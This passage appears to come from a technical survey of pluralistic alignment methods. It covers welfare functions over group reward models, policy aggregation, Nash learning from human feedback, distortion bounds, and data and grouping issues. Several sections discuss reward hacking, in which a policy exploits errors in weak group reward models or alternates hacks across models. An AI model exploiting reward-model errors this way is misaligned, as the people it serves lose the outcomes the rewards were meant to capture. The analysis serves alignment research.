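When one group was much smaller, pooled training left it worse off than the original model did. On the first pair, the pooled reward model correctly predicted 42% of the smaller group's choices, compared with 72% of the larger group's. Worst-off training avoided this outcome, but it apparently had equal numbers of annotators from each group, so it is fairer to compare it with pooled training on equal groups. In that comparison, its advantage was 8 points in one case and 3 points or less in the other five. The win rates are based on 50 prompts, so a single answer can change one by about two points.

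### Other rules, and the problem of scale

Serving the worst-off group is only one way to share benefits. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse three welfare functions, which turn the groups' average rewards into one number. If $V_m$ is the average reward that a policy earns from group $m$'s model, and there are $M$ groups, the functions are

$$J_{\text{utilitarian}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} V_m, \qquad J_{\text{Nash}} = \Big(\prod_{m} V_m\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad J_{\text{egalitarian}} = \min_m V_m$$

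The egalitarian function is the worst-off rule without its KL penalty. The Nash function lies between the other two because it is a product, which any small factor lowers. In the following example, a different policy maximises each function.

| Policy | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 3.2 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 4 |
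| Z | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | **4.2** |

As with ensembles, the result depends on each model's scale and zero point, which comparisons don't fix. Adding 10 points to all of group 2's scores makes the egalitarian rule choose X. Adding 10 points to both groups' scores makes the Nash rule choose X. Tripling group 2's scores makes the utilitarian rule choose Y instead of X. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to keep every reward positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may favour a different policy. They also cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods of this kind, including their own, can reward dishonest reporting.

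Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the scale problem by using people's reward functions to rank whole policies. A policy's score for each person is the share of all possible policies that are no better for that person. Stretching or shifting the person's rewards doesn't change this score. A Borda-style rule picks the policy with the highest total score. A fairer rule, max-quantile, makes the lowest score as high as possible, and the researchers prove that this score can always reach at least $1/e$, or about 37%.

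They compared the rules in a simulation of five warehouses, where a policy can inspect one warehouse at a time to prevent accidents. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. The table shows the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, and the geometric mean of people's rewards, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean |
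|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda over policies | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Even the worst-off rule produced an unequal result, because a person whose penalties were on a larger scale looked worse off than the others. A language model has far too many possible policies to rank this way without further approximation. Alamdari and colleagues also assume they know each person's rewards accurately, so the simulation has no reward errors for a policy to exploit.

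### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach gives up on scores altogether. In Nash learning from human feedback, which shares only its name with the Nash welfare function, developers predict how often people would prefer one response to another. The policy then aims to do as well as possible against its toughest rival:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice the policy trains against versions of itself, with a KL penalty on both policies.

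In the earlier vote where the pooled score favoured B, this method would always give A, because A beats both other responses. If no response beats all the others, the policy mixes them. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y, 70% prefer Y to Z and 60% prefer Z to X. The best policy gives X 40% of the time, Y 20% and Z 40%, and no rival wins more than half of its comparisons with that mixture.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare how much average benefit this method and standard training can each lose. In their model, each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses a response worth $u$ over one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(b(u-v))$, so choices follow values more reliably when $b$ is larger. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the policy it produces.

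The bound for Nash learning follows from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For any $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma(b(u-v)) - 1 \;\le\; 2b\Big(\frac{u}{4} - \ell v\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(b) - \tfrac12}{b}$$

The left-hand side is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it. A Nash policy with average value $W$ doesn't lose on average to any rival, including the one with the highest average value, $W^*$. Averaging both sides over people and responses therefore gives $0 \le W/4 - \ell W^*$, and so

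$$\frac{W^*}{W} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\ell} = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

At $b = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best possible average value. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher percentage from one comparison per person.

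For large $b$, standard training has a distortion of at least about $b$, roughly twice as bad, even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. It can be infinite if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

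Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole, so some groups may still do badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy answer different users differently. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The theoretical guarantee allows more error for smaller groups, and its main error term is ten times as large for a group a hundredth of the size.

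Both guarantees apply to responses that people have compared. Gölz and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of predicting preferences on one prompt from preferences on another. A language model needs such predictions, and even without a scalar score, its policy could learn to produce responses that the preference model wrongly predicts will win.

### What the data must record

Several of these rules depend on how strongly people feel. One comparison per annotator can't reveal this, as the earlier example of two populations with identical votes showed. A second answer from each person helps, because indifferent people often change their choice and people with firm views rarely do.

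Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole mix of preferences in a population. The proofs assume that a response's value is a weighted sum of known features and that some mild further conditions hold. But collecting a second comparison from each person isn't enough on its own. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to standard training and Nash learning however many comparisons each person makes, because both methods count votes without using which votes came from the same person.

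Developers also have to decide how to group people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that it can be unclear which group someone belongs to, that very small groups may have too little data, and that large ones may hide disagreements among their members.

### Fairer representation and exploitable errors

Separate models can bring the proxy closer to the true reward when the true reward depends on several groups' interests. In the college-advice example, a reward model for low-income students would at least favour answers that mention Pell Grants, which the pooled model penalised. But each group's model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, so it can still give high scores to bad answers.

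To find out whether group models withstand more optimisation, researchers would need to train policies against them with increasing strength and track each group's true reward, as Gao and colleagues did for one reward model. None of the experiments described above does this, and no other published test of group models seems to either.

The main reason to expect separate models to help is that a bad response may have to score highly on several of them at once. It would have to if training used the lowest score each response receives. But worst-off training uses the lowest of the groups' average scores, which a policy can raise by alternating between hacks that exploit different models, as in the earlier example with two reward models.

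The strongest reason to doubt that it does is that each group's model learns from less data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) measured the effect on a simulated minority in two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews. The majority cared only that the reviews were short, while the minority also wanted them to be positive. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted short ones.

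The researchers compared two versions of worst-off training. One used a separate reward model for each group. In the other, the groups' models shared a layer of features learned from everyone's comparisons. The table gives the minority's average true score. Worst-off training on the true rewards reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
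|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Learned rewards always did worse than the true ones, and on reviews the gap widened steadily as the minority shrank. On mathematics the results were less regular, and separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. These are final scores, so they can't show whether the minority's true reward rose and then fell during training. They also don't include a pooled reward model, which might have served the minority better or worse.

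Training for the worst-off group also gives an inaccurate reward model disproportionate influence. Suppose ten groups are equally well served, and each group's model estimates its average reward with normally distributed error. The standard deviation is 0.1 points for nine groups and 1 point for the tenth, which has little data. The tenth group then looks worst off about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all the models were equally accurate, and training concentrates on the least reliable score. The rest of the time, the tenth group's score is usually too high, which could hide dissatisfaction.

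That concentration is risky if inaccurate models are also easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on less data generally withstood less optimisation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which studies image generators, hypothesises the same link between weak reward models and hacking.

Sharing features between the groups' models reduces the shortage of data, but an error in the shared layer can raise every group's score at once. Even fully separate models may share errors. Afrin and Shihab note this about ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

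Zhong and colleagues address model error directly. For each group, they find a range of reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, then judge a policy by the least favourable combination of these functions. A policy that relies on poorly tested kinds of response therefore gets a low score. They prove that the resulting loss of welfare shrinks as the data grow, if rewards are linear in known features and the comparisons cover the kinds of response that the best policy would give. This protection comes from the cautious scoring, not the separate groups. Zhu and colleagues had already analysed the same technique for a single reward model in 2023, so developers could use it without dividing their annotators.
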